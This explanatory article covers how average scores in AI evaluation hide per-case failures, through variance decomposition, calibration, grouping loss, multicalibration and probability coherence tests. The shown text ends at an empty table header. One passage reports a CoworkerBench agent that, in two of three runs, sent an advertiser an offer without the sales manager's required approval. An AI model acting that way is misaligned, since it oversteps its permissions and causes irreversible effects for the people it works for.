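# When average scores pass and individual cases fail in AI evaluation

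## How an average can hide failures in single cases

An evaluator gives an AI system a set of questions or tasks, grades what it does, and reports the result. Developers use these results to compare models, and companies and regulators use them to judge whether a system is fit for service. They usually receive an aggregate score, which is one number computed over many cases, such as mean accuracy, calibration error or a violation rate. A system can get a good aggregate score and still contradict itself, lose abilities when its developer updates it, or fail one group of users most of the time. This can happen even when the benchmark is sound and the reporting is honest, because it follows from how averages work.

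### The case and its success rate

A case is a single unit on which a system succeeds or fails, such as a question, task, conversation or user. Language models and agents (models connected to software tools) usually produce their output by random sampling, so they can succeed at a case on one attempt and fail on the next. The per-case success rate is the share of repeated attempts at one case that succeed. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) distinguishes the true rate, which nobody observes, from its estimate C/N, where C is the number of successes and N the number of attempts. In the paper's worked example, an agent gets one task 75% of the time, with a success rate of 0.2, and another task 25% of the time, with a success rate of 0.8. Its mean success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35, which is not its rate on either task.

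The evaluator chooses what to count as a case, and that choice determines which failures the results can show. Suppose 100 users hold ten conversations each, and 50 of the 1,000 conversations fail. If each conversation is a case, the failure rate is 5%. If each user is a case, the 50 failures could be one failed conversation for each of 50 users, or all ten conversations for each of five users.

The mathematics benchmark MGSM contains 250 problems in several languages, for a total of 2,500 questions. If a model solves a problem in one language and misses it in another, counting by question records one success and one failure, while counting by problem records an inconsistency. Miller (2024) points out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that results on translations of the same problem are not independent. Using the problem as the unit raises the standard error on MGSM from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage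 points, which makes the score less precise.

In office automation, it may make sense to treat a whole type of task as a single case. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tests 33 types of task, each in ten variants with different records and field values. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 78.7% of the variants, but it handled all ten variants of only 40.6% of the types. A manager who wants to hand over a type of task and stop supervising it needs the lower figure. A case can also be a particular set-up of an agent, with its instructions, time limit and underlying model. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran each of several hundred set-ups five times on each of four scientific tasks, and in 42% of them the agent finished some runs but not others.

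### Two models that both score 80%

Suppose a test has 1,000 tasks. Model A succeeds on each task with probability 0.8, independently at every attempt. Model B always succeeds on 800 of the tasks and always fails on the other 200. Both score 80% on average. If each model attempts a randomly chosen task five times, Model A has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of succeeding every time, while Model B has an 80% chance, because it always succeeds on 80% of the tasks.

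Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, locates the difference. When every result is 0 or 1, the total variance depends only on the mean μ and equals μ(1 − μ), so it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for both models. A standard identity, the law of total variance, splits that total in two. With pᵢ for the success rate on task i:

total variance = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ across tasks

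The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is the variance within tasks, which measures how much repeated attempts at one task differ. The variance of pᵢ is the variance between tasks, which measures how much tasks differ in difficulty for this model.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 80% | 80% |
| All five attempts at a random task succeed | 33% | 80% |
| At least one of the five succeeds | 99.97% | 80% |
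| Variance within tasks | 0.16 | 0 |
| Variance between tasks | 0 | 0.16 |

A single attempt per task cannot tell the two apart. The evaluator sees roughly 800 successes and 200 failures either way, and has no sign of whether a second attempt would reproduce them. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make this the starting point of their case against relying on accuracy alone. Their measure of outcome consistency averages (2pᵢ − 1)² over tasks, which gives 0.36 for model A and 1 for model B. (With only five attempts per task, model A would come out nearer 0.49, since observed rates scatter around the true one and the square rewards scatter.)

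The two models also need different repairs. If the answers can be compared, a majority vote over five attempts raises model A's score to about 94%. Retrying does not help model B, but an operator who knows which 200 tasks the model fails can send them to someone else. Model A's operator cannot always retry, either. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in simulated offices, and in one task the agent had to get a sales manager's approval before offering an advertiser a replacement slot. The same agent passed once in three runs. In the other two, it sent the offer without approval, and a later correction could not undo a message the advertiser had already received.

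Real systems fall between two extremes: having the same success rate on every task, and always passing some tasks while always failing the rest. The best agent in CoworkerBench, Astra 6.2 at its highest effort, solved 68.2% of tasks on a single run. If it had that same success rate on every task, it would solve about 32% of tasks in all three runs and 97% at least once. If every task were all-or-nothing, both figures would be 68.2%. Barres and colleagues measured 50.0% in all three runs and 84.0% at least once. Agents can also differ in how consistent they are. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, Grok and Sol each passed 20 of 25 tasks at least once in eight attempts, but Sol passed eight tasks on every attempt and Grok passed one.

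Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose reporting the split as one number, the intraclass correlation, which is the between-task share of the total variance. It is 0 for model A and 1 for model B. They ran an agent built on GPT-4o 64 times per question on the hardest level of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and obtained 0.304, so about 70% of the variance came from differences between reruns of the same question. A low value doesn't always mean that a model is unreliable. A model that succeeds 99% of the time on every task also has an intraclass correlation of 0, because none of its small variance is between tasks.

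Removing the randomness from a model's answers does not remove the failures. Miller describes a true/false test on which a model's success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At the normal sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is), the variance is 1/6 within questions and 1/12 between them. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, and the whole variance of 1/4 lies between questions. The mean stays at 50%, but the model now passes half the questions every time and fails the other half every time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found the same shift in real comparisons between pairs of models on a coding benchmark. Most of the variance was between questions at temperature 0.2 and within questions at 0.8, while the total was similar.

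### Four ways in which a pass hides failures

An average score can stay the same when gains and losses cancel out. Suppose a model passes 80% of 1,000 tasks, and an update fixes 50 failures but breaks 50 tasks that used to pass. The score is still 80%, but the results of 100 tasks have changed, and people who relied on the 50 broken ones are worse off. Evaluators call these new failures negative flips. Similar totals can also hide differences between models. In *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied 1,348 models on 5,761 questions and found that models with similar accuracy can succeed on different questions. One such pair differed by only 14 correct answers in total.

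An average can hide failures that are concentrated in a small group. If a system succeeds on 98% of 950 cases from one group and 40% of 50 cases from another, its overall score is 95.1%. A group that supplies 5% of the cases can lower the score by at most five points, even if the system fails all of them. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, measured how evenly performance was spread across the subject areas of 19 benchmarks. They found large differences, and the uneven benchmarks were more likely to overstate broad competence. Agents in CoworkerBench were weaker on one kind of demand, passing 61.3% of the checks that called for discretion and fairness, compared with 92.8% of those whose difficulty was technical.

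A group that is missing from the test has no effect on the average score. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, prove a version of this for question difficulty. If a model improves only within a band of difficulty narrower than the widest gap between neighbouring questions, then in the worst case no number of repeated runs will reveal the improvement. The same reasoning applies when a model gets worse only within such a band.

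Average accuracy can hide contradictions between a model's answers about the same case. For example, a test might contain 1,000 yes/no questions, each asked once plainly and once negated. A model that answers both forms correctly for 900 questions and answers "yes" to both forms of the other 100 gets 1,900 of 2,000 answers right, or 95%. A model that answers both forms correctly for 950 questions and both incorrectly for the other 50 also scores 95%, but never contradicts itself. Calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, is also an average over many cases and can hide the same contradictions.

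An average can also hide a rare but severe failure. Suppose two agents each fail 10 of 1,000 tasks, so both score 99%. One causes ten losses of $10, while the other causes nine losses of $10 and one of $100,000. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would still score well if safety were averaged in. Their separate safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. This score also combines different cases. On their severity scale, an agent with 4% low-severity violations (weight 0.25) and an agent with 1% high-severity violations (weight 1) both get 0.99.

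### Compare within each case, then average

It may seem odd to object to averages and then to report a mismatch rate, which is itself an average. The difference lies in the order of operations. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the results on case i, scored 1 or 0, under two conditions such as two model versions or two wordings of a question. An evaluator can average first and then compare:

change in score = | average of aᵢ − average of bᵢ |

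or compare first, within each case, and then average:

mismatch rate = average of | aᵢ − bᵢ |

If the evaluator averages the scores before comparing them, a case that went from wrong to right offsets one that went from right to wrong. The mismatch rate counts both cases, so it is never smaller than the size of the change in average score, and the two are equal only if every change goes in the same direction. The update that repaired 50 tasks and broke 50 left the average score unchanged but had a mismatch rate of 10%.

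In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured both quantities for 13 models, all now old. They reworded benchmark questions without changing the meaning, then compared each model's answer to the original wording with its most common answer across wordings. For Qwen-3 1.7B, a small model, accuracy on the factual benchmark TruthfulQA changed by 0.00 points, while the mismatch rate was 23.12%. Only some of those mismatches were right and wrong answers cancelling out. The graders used three labels (correct, incorrect, not attempted), so a switch from a wrong answer to no answer also counts as a mismatch, though it doesn't affect accuracy. The much larger GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern on SimpleQA, another factual benchmark, where accuracy changed by 0.10 points and the mismatch rate was 13.94%.

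A high mismatch rate can arise from random variation alone, so it does not by itself show that the change of wording or version had any effect. If model A runs twice on its 1,000 tasks, the expected change in score is zero, but the two runs disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of tasks, whereas model B's runs never disagree. Real agents can behave more like A than their total scores suggest. In one example from *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a scientific simulator, total accuracy varied between reruns with a standard deviation of 5.5 points, while 59% of the individual questions flipped. To attribute mismatches to an update or a rewording, an evaluator has to subtract the noise floor, which is the apparent inconsistency that random variation between identical requests would produce by itself.

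### Inferring from the group to the case

Anyone who reads an 80% score as "this task has an 80% chance of success" commits the ecological fallacy, which is inferring facts about individuals from facts about their group. The inference happens to be right for model A, but it is wrong for every one of model B's 1,000 tasks. The sociologist William Robinson gave the classic demonstration of the fallacy in 1950 with US census data. Immigrants were more often illiterate than people born in the country, yet states with more immigrants had lower illiteracy because immigrants tended to settle where the native-born population was more literate.

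Simpson's paradox is the case in which a comparison reverses when the groups are pooled. The statistician Edward Simpson described it in 1951, though *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (2025) traces similar observations back to Karl Pearson in 1899 and Udny Yule in 1903. Suppose a company compares two versions of an assistant on live requests, and the new version happens to receive most of the hard ones:

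| Requests | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 720 of 800 (90%) | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| Hard | 80 of 200 (40%) | 400 of 800 (50%) |
| All | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 590 of 1,000 (59%) |

The new version scores higher on both easy and hard requests, but its total is 21 points lower. This reversal can happen only when the two versions receive different mixes of requests. If both answer the same fixed set of questions, each group has the same weight in both totals, so a version that scores higher in every group must also score higher overall. Live traffic can give each version a different mix, so comparisons based on it can show this reversal.

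A milder failure can still occur with a fixed set, when an effect present in some groups disappears from the total. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026), a study in alignment research (the work of making models behave as their developers intend), examined whether training a model to be less biased about one attribute makes it more biased about others. The data pooled over all contexts showed no such harm, but the ambiguous contexts, analyzed separately, showed significant deterioration for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

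## What calibration promises about a single case

Many AI systems attach a confidence to each answer, such as "70% sure", and people use it to decide which answers to check. Calibration, the usual test of these numbers, compares average confidence with accuracy over many answers, so a model can pass even if its confidence is far off in most individual cases.

### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if, for every value p, a share p of the answers given confidence p are right:

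P(correct | confidence = p) = p

Few answers have exactly the same confidence, so evaluators sort them into bins. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, use 20 bins of equal width and compute the root-mean-square calibration error:

RMSCE = √( Σ (n_b / N) × (acc_b − conf_b)² )

The sum runs over the bins, where n_b is the number of answers in bin b, acc_b is the share of them that are right, and conf_b is their mean confidence. N is the total number of answers. Another common measure, the expected calibration error (ECE), averages the absolute gaps |acc_b − conf_b| with the same weights. Suppose a model gives 600 answers at 90% confidence, of which 85% are right, and 400 at 60% confidence, of which 50% are right. The gaps are 5 and 10 points, the ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 points, and the RMSCE is about 7.4 points.

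A model that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence gets a perfect result on both measures. Suppose it answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and states 70% every time. All 1,000 answers fall into one bin, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the calibration error is zero. But the model states 70% both for questions it always gets right and for questions it always gets wrong, so its confidence doesn't help someone choose which answers to check. Evaluators can catch this by also measuring discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The constant model scores 50%, no better than chance.

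Calibration also depends on the set of questions. Matta and colleagues point out that a model with zero calibration error on a whole benchmark can have a large error on part of it. Their example is the set of questions the model gets wrong, where any confidence above zero is too high. Their conclusion is right, but the example is an unfair test, because even an ideal forecaster would fail on cases picked by their outcomes. A fair test uses groups that someone could have chosen beforehand, for instance by topic or language.

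### One confidence for two different groups

Suppose half of the 1,000 questions are on familiar topics and half on unfamiliar ones, and the model again states 70% throughout:

| Questions | Right | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Error in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar topics | 450 of 500 | 90% | 70% | 20 points too low |
| Unfamiliar topics | 250 of 500 | 50% | 70% | 20 points too high |
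| All | 700 of 1,000 | 70% | 70% | 0 |

The model is perfectly calibrated overall, yet its stated confidence of 70% is 20 points too low on familiar topics and 20 points too high on unfamiliar ones. If a company has staff check every answer with a confidence below 60%, they will check none of these, and all 300 wrong answers will reach customers. If the model stated 90% and 50% instead, the same rule would send the 500 answers on unfamiliar topics to the staff, who could catch 250 of the 300 errors.

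Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found nearly the same pattern in real answers. They took Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and examined its answers to computer-security questions that a separate predictor had rated 70–80% likely to be right. Mean confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, which looks well calibrated. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% for the other 53 answers. Mean confidence was about 76% in both groups. The percentages imply that the weaker group had only 34 answers, so its accuracy is uncertain by about 17 points either way, but even the top of that range, about 67%, is well below 76%.

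Calibration can also vary by language. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) measured calibration in eight model families and over 100 languages. Models trained mainly on English, such as Llama 3, were calibrated only in English, so a test in English alone would have missed their poor calibration in other languages. Aya, a family built to be multilingual, was overconfident in every language.

A calibrated predictor can also contradict itself, so coherence needs to be tested separately. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, constructs a calibrated predictor whose probabilities for an event and its negation never add up to one.

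### Calibration error, grouping loss and noise

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. It is a proper score, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, start from a known result that splits any such score into three parts. Write s for the stated confidence, c for the average success rate of all cases given that confidence, and q for the true success rate of the single case. For the Brier score:

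expected score = average of (s − c)² + average of (c − q)² + average of q(1 − q)

The first term is the squared calibration error. The second is the grouping loss, which measures how much true success rates vary among cases that received the same confidence. The third is irreducible noise, which would remain even if the forecaster knew every q. In the two-group example, the calibration error is 0, the grouping loss is 0.2² = 0.04, and the noise is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.17, for a total of 0.21.

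This is the law of total variance again, applied to cases with the same confidence. If models A and B from the previous section both state 80% confidence on every task, both are perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.16. Model A has the same chance of success on every task, so the whole 0.16 is noise, and no forecaster could do better. Model B always fails the same 200 tasks, so the whole 0.16 is grouping loss, and a forecaster who knew which tasks those were would score 0. An evaluator can't tell the two models apart from the Brier score or the calibration error.

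The difficulty in measuring grouping loss is that q is usually unknown. An evaluator who can run a model many times on one case can estimate its per-case success rate directly. With only one result per case, Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound:

1. Sort the cases into bins by confidence. About 15 bins are enough.
2. Within each bin, use half of the cases to fit a decision tree, which divides them into regions where accuracy differs as much as possible. The tree can use any features of the case; the authors used the network's internal representation of the input.
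3. In the other half, compute the accuracy of each region and its squared difference from the accuracy of the whole bin. Average these, weighting each region by its size.
4. Subtract the differences that chance alone would produce in regions of that size, and the part caused by putting slightly different confidences into one bin.

The halves must be separate because a tree can always find regions that differ by luck in the data it was fitted to. For the computer-security answers above, with the reasoning split instead of a tree, step 3 gives about 0.039, or about 0.037 after correcting for chance. The result is a lower bound because success rates can also vary inside each region. A high estimate is therefore good evidence of a problem, but a low one may only mean that the tree missed the features that matter.

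Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested 15 image classifiers. Most had substantial grouping loss on unusual renditions of familiar objects, such as paintings, toys and tattoos, but there was little or none on ordinary photographs like those used in training. A language model that sorted questions by topic showed the same difference between new topics and those it had been trained on. A check on familiar data can therefore miss grouping loss that will appear when a deployed model meets new kinds of input. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies the same lower bound to the confidence of large language models.

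Recalibration, the standard repair for a badly calibrated model, replaces each stated confidence with the accuracy observed at that confidence. Every case that had 70% gets the same new number, so recalibration does not remove grouping loss. In the example with two groups, it would change nothing because 70% is already the right average. Removing grouping loss requires information that distinguishes between cases with the same stated confidence.

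### Multicalibration

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed a stronger requirement called multicalibration. An evaluator chooses a large collection of groups, which may overlap. A predictor is multicalibrated if it is calibrated, within a tolerance α, in every group. In the example above, predicting 70% for everyone fails this requirement if the collection includes the unfamiliar topics.

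They were concerned about discrimination. A lender that gives every member of a disadvantaged community the community's average chance of repaying a loan is calibrated for that community, but it turns away the members who would repay. Checking calibration by race or gender would not reveal this. They therefore require calibration in every group that a simple computation can identify from the data, such as all people who share a combination of four attributes. They do not require it in every possible group, because that would take a perfect prediction for each person, which no small sample can support.

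Their algorithm corrects one group at a time:

1. Give every case a prediction of 50%.
2. For each group and each level of confidence, compare the average prediction with the share of cases that succeeded.
3. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, shift the predictions of all cases in that group and at that level by the difference.
4. Repeat until no group needs a correction.

The procedure has to stop because each correction reduces the total squared error between the predictions and the true rates by at least a fixed amount, and that error is limited at the start. The procedure can also begin with an existing model's confidences. In the two-group example, where the model starts at 70%, one correction moves the familiar topics to 90% and another moves the unfamiliar ones to 50%, which lowers the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.17. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that such post-processing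 can reduce accuracy only slightly, and that a large change to the predictions always improves it.

Multicalibration's main requirement is labelled data. The amount needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from 100 groups to 10,000 doubles that factor. Small groups and strict tolerances require much more data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) establishes how the requirement depends on the permitted error ε, measured by ECE. If the number of groups may grow as ε shrinks, multicalibration needs on the order of 1/ε³ labelled cases, ignoring logarithmic factors. The original algorithm's guarantee needed about 1/ε⁷. Ordinary calibration needs only about 1/ε², because a developer can satisfy it with a constant predictor, which requires estimating just one average. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as much data for multicalibration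 and four times as much for ordinary calibration.

An evaluator who only wants to check a finished model can make a rougher estimate. With 50 labelled answers from one group at 70% confidence, the observed accuracy has a margin of about 13 points either way, which is small enough to detect a 20-point error but not a 5-point one. Ten groups with ten confidence levels each would need 5,000 labelled answers to get 50 for every combination, if the groups do not overlap and the answers are evenly spread.

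Some definitions of multicalibration protect small groups less than the name suggests. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* multiplies each group's error by the group's share of all cases, so a 20-point error in a group with 5% of the cases counts as only one point. Fedorova and colleagues likewise allow a larger error in a smaller group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues apply the same tolerance to every group above a minimum size, which suits an evaluator worried about a minority of users.

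Fedorova and colleagues tested multicalibration on Qwen3-8B's answers to four benchmarks. They compared recalibrating all answers as one group with correcting them by topic, by features of the model's written reasoning, and by both. A second language model identified these features by answering questions about each piece of reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. The table gives Brier scores on answers they had not used for the corrections.

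| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| All answers together | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| By topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| By reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| By topic and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Most of the gain came from ordinary recalibration, which shows how poor the initial confidences were. Correcting by group then helped on every benchmark. Grouping by reasoning features was more useful than grouping by topic on three of the four, but topics did better on PopQA, so the most useful groups depend on the data. The paper also proves that adding groups can help only if they expose errors that the existing groups miss, which makes finding them a task for error analysis.

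The evidence is limited to one small model, and each predictor worked best on the benchmark its labels came from. A developer who wants the same benefit in deployment would need labelled answers to questions that resemble real requests.

### Conformal prediction and the single input

Conformal prediction takes a different approach to uncertainty. It replaces a confidence with a range or set of possible answers that contains the truth at a chosen rate, such as 95%. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a simple version for numerical predictions. The user fits a model on half of the data and measures its errors on the other half. The user then finds an error size that about 95% of those errors do not exceed, and draws a range of that size on both sides of each new prediction. If new cases come from the same source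 as the old ones, the range contains the truth at least 95% of the time, however bad the model is. (A bad model just gets wide ranges.)

The 95% is an average over all cases. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor who predicts a range for how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. If 5% of patients are under 25, the ranges could be wrong for all of them and right for everyone else, and still be right for 95% of patients overall.

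A patient would prefer a range with a 95% chance of containing the true outcome for someone with exactly their age, history and symptoms. Vladimir Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. When inputs vary continuously, the data contain no earlier patient with exactly the same features. Similar patients are informative only if outcomes change gradually from one patient to the next, and a guarantee without assumptions must hold even if they change abruptly. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that any method with such a guarantee must include each possible value at least 95% of the time, for every patient. A useless method can meet this requirement by returning the full range of possible values 95% of the time and an empty range otherwise.

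Barber and colleagues show that a weaker guarantee, such as 95% coverage in every group that contains at least 10% of patients, is nearly as hard to achieve. A method can achieve it with 99.5% coverage overall, because if only 0.5% of all patients fall outside their ranges, at most 5% of any such group can. But the ranges then become very wide, and they prove that no method can do essentially better. They obtain useful guarantees when the user names a limited collection of groups in advance, though the ranges widen as the collection becomes more complex. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) reviews later methods, which also aim for weaker targets, such as coverage among cases close to a given one.

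The impossibility result applies to inputs that never exactly recur. An evaluator who can run one task 50 times can estimate its success rate by assuming only that the runs are independent and have the same chance of success. But most requests from real users are new, so for those the evaluator must either make further assumptions or accept a guarantee about groups of requests.

### Whether one case has a true probability

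The decomposition of the Brier score used q, the true success rate of a single case, but such a number may not exist. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) considers Karl, a student about to take a statistics exam. His risk of failing could be the share of other exams he has failed, the share of other students who failed this exam, or the share of his repeated attempts at it that he failed. These numbers usually differ. An evaluator who wants the chance that a model will answer a given question correctly could likewise use the model's record on other questions, other models' record on this question, or this model's repeated attempts at it. Even repeated attempts do not establish a true rate if each one affects the next, as when failing makes Karl lose confidence or when an agent keeps a memory between runs.

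Every case belongs to many groups with different success rates, and nothing in the data determines which group gives the case its probability. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It has practical consequences in medicine. Stern (2010) points out in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* that well-validated methods can assign very different risks to the same patient because they use different risk factors.

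Using all the available information about a case does not solve the problem, because the more detailed the description, the fewer cases match it, until only the case itself is left. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) notes that modern predictors often work with data this detailed, so a probability can no longer mean the success rate among identical cases. With enough detail, the probability may even become 0 or 1. For example, a language model's answer to a question is fixed once the random numbers used in sampling are known, so someone who knew them and the right answer could predict with certainty whether the model would answer correctly.

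*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) raises a serious objection to a common defence of calibrated scores, that 70% means the same thing for everyone who receives it. The paper argues that this defence assumes a solution to the reference class problem. Anyone who had such a solution could work out each person's probability directly and would not need calibration's assurance.

The best reply gives up the claim to know individual probabilities and relies on what data can test. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) observes that we can measure averages over large enough groups but not the probability of one case. Multicalibration makes a predictor agree with many such averages at once. Dawid had reached a similar position through a series of stricter tests for weather forecasters. Suppose it rains only on odd-numbered days and a forecaster always says 50%. The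 forecasts pass the ordinary test of calibration but fail when tested on odd-numbered days alone. The strictest test covers every set of days that someone could select in advance using the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days.

Dawid's main result is that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass this strictest test, their forecasts must become nearly identical in the long run. Group averages therefore constrain individual forecasts quite tightly, but they never fix the forecast for any one day, because changing a finite number of forecasts doesn't affect long-run averages. No method is guaranteed to pass the test whatever the weather does. Dawid concludes that forecasters should be judged against outcomes in suitably chosen groups, not on how close they come to objective individual risks, because "there are no such things". *A Unifying Perspective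 on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) is slightly more optimistic about single cases, holding that good past calibration gives some reason to expect a small error on the next prediction.

On this view, a probability is right or wrong only relative to the information it is based on. For someone who knew only the topic and the stated confidence, a computer-security answer had about a 75% chance of being right. For someone who had also seen that the model was split between several answers, the chance was about 50%. Dawid advises using the more detailed information when it is available, though the resulting number is harder to validate. Here the 50% is based on 34 answers, compared with 87 for the 75%.

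## Testing whether a model's probabilities agree with one another

An evaluator usually can't know the right probability for a single case, but can check whether a model's answers to logically related questions about that case are coherent, meaning that together they obey the laws of probability. For example, a model that gives a claim a probability of 0.7 should give the claim's negation 0.3. This check needs no labelled data, so it works even when the true outcomes arrive late or never.

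### The sure loss

Suppose a model gives 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, and a trader treats these numbers as fair prices. The trader buys one contract that pays $1 if the claim is true and another that pays $1 if it is false. Together they cost $1.30, but only one pays out, so the trader loses $0.30 either way. If the model had given 0.4 and 0.3, the trader would have sold both contracts for a total of $0.70 and then owed $1, again losing $0.30. In the twentieth century, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed this into a general argument that anyone whose probabilities break the laws of probability can be led into bets that lose money in every outcome. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

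Few people use a model's probabilities as betting prices, but software often acts on them in a similar way. Kato describes a support system that asks a model for the probability that a ticket is a refund request and, separately, the probability that it is any other request. The ticket goes to billing if the first probability is above a threshold, and to first-line support if the second is. With a threshold of 0.5, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 send the ticket to both teams, and 0.4 and 0.3 send it to neither.

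Incoherence also makes probabilities less accurate. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.6. If the claim is true, the squared errors add up to 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45, and if it is false, they add up to 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65. The probabilities sum to 0.3 more than 1, and subtracting half of that excess from each gives 0.55 and 0.45, whose squared errors add up to 0.405 if the claim is true and 0.605 if it is false. The correction reduces the total by 0.045 in both cases. Joel Predd and colleagues proved more generally in 2009 that for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set gets a better score whatever happens.

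*Evaluating superhuman models with consistency checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied such tests to language models on tasks where nobody can verify the answers. *Consistency checks for language model forecasters* (Paleka and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasters by the profit a trader could make from their contradictions. Forecasters with fewer contradictions tended to be more accurate. But this is a correlation across forecasters, and an evaluator also needs to know what a contradiction implies about a single case.

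### Ten questions about one case

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration: Do a Typed-Decision Model's Probabilities Obey the Probability Axioms?*, provide a procedure for testing whether a model's probabilities agree with one another. They tested Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that answers yes/no and multiple-choice questions with probabilities instead of text, and compared it with Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model. Their 160 cases came from two datasets. In 100 cases, the model had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In the other 60, it had to decide whether passages from a medical paper supported the answer yes, no or maybe.

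The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a case and a set of labels of which exactly one applies. Repeat the definitions of the labels in every question.
2. For each label, ask whether it applies, whether it does not apply, and whether one of the other labels applies. Ask once which label applies. Three labels require ten questions, each sent in a separate request so that no answer can influence another.
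3. Measure how far the answers depart from each relation that probability theory requires.
4. Repeat the identical requests to measure the noise floor.
5. Check whether differences between models remain when their confidence is similar, and when the probabilities are read out in another way.

For a label X, s is the probability of "the label is X", n of "the label is not X", d of "the label is one of the other two", and c is the probability of X in the multiple-choice question. The table shows the average violation of each relation. The figures for Qwen use its first-token readout, which is the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no" as the next word.

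| Relation | Coherence requires | Jev | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | s + n = 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 |
| Negation as a list of alternatives | s + d = 1 | 0.054 | 0.343 |
| Two wordings of one event | n = d | 0.060 | 0.106 |
| Partition | s for the three labels adds up to 1 | 0.141 | 0.319 |
| Disjunction | d = sum of s for the other two labels | 0.138 | 0.158 |
| Monotonicity | s for one label is at most n or d for another | 0.013 | 0.033 |
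| Question format | s = c | 0.091 | 0.131 |

These figures are averages of absolute values, so random variation alone would make them positive. Li and colleagues estimate that contribution by asking every question twice. With subscripts for the two runs:

noise floor = average of | (s₁ − s₂) + (n₁ − n₂) | / √2

The difference between two runs contains the noise of both, and dividing it by √2 gives the noise of one. This is exact if the noise is independent and normally distributed. Jev's noise floor was 0.013, about a fifth of its negation violation of 0.064. Qwen's noise floor, measured on 20 cases, was 0.006, compared with a negation violation of 0.293.

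The more confident of two models can also look more coherent, because a model that gives 0.99 to nearly everything it accepts and 0.01 to everything it rejects has small violations on most pairs. Li and colleagues therefore compared the systems on 253 pairs where their values of s differed by at most 0.1. Jev's violation fell to 0.028, while Qwen's was still 0.257. They also removed labels such as "contradiction", whose negation is a double negative that a model might misread. The gap widened, with violations of 0.057 for Jev and 0.385 for Qwen.

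They did not control for rewording. Jev's probabilities for "not X" and "one of the other two", which describe the same event, differed by 0.060 on average, about as large as its negation violation. Part of the violation may therefore be sensitivity to wording rather than a failure to handle negation.

### How the readout changes the result

Li and colleagues also tried a verbalized readout, in which Qwen writes out its probabilities for "yes" and "no". The three systems answered the same 480 pairs of a statement and its negation:

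| | Jev | Qwen, first-token | Qwen, verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|
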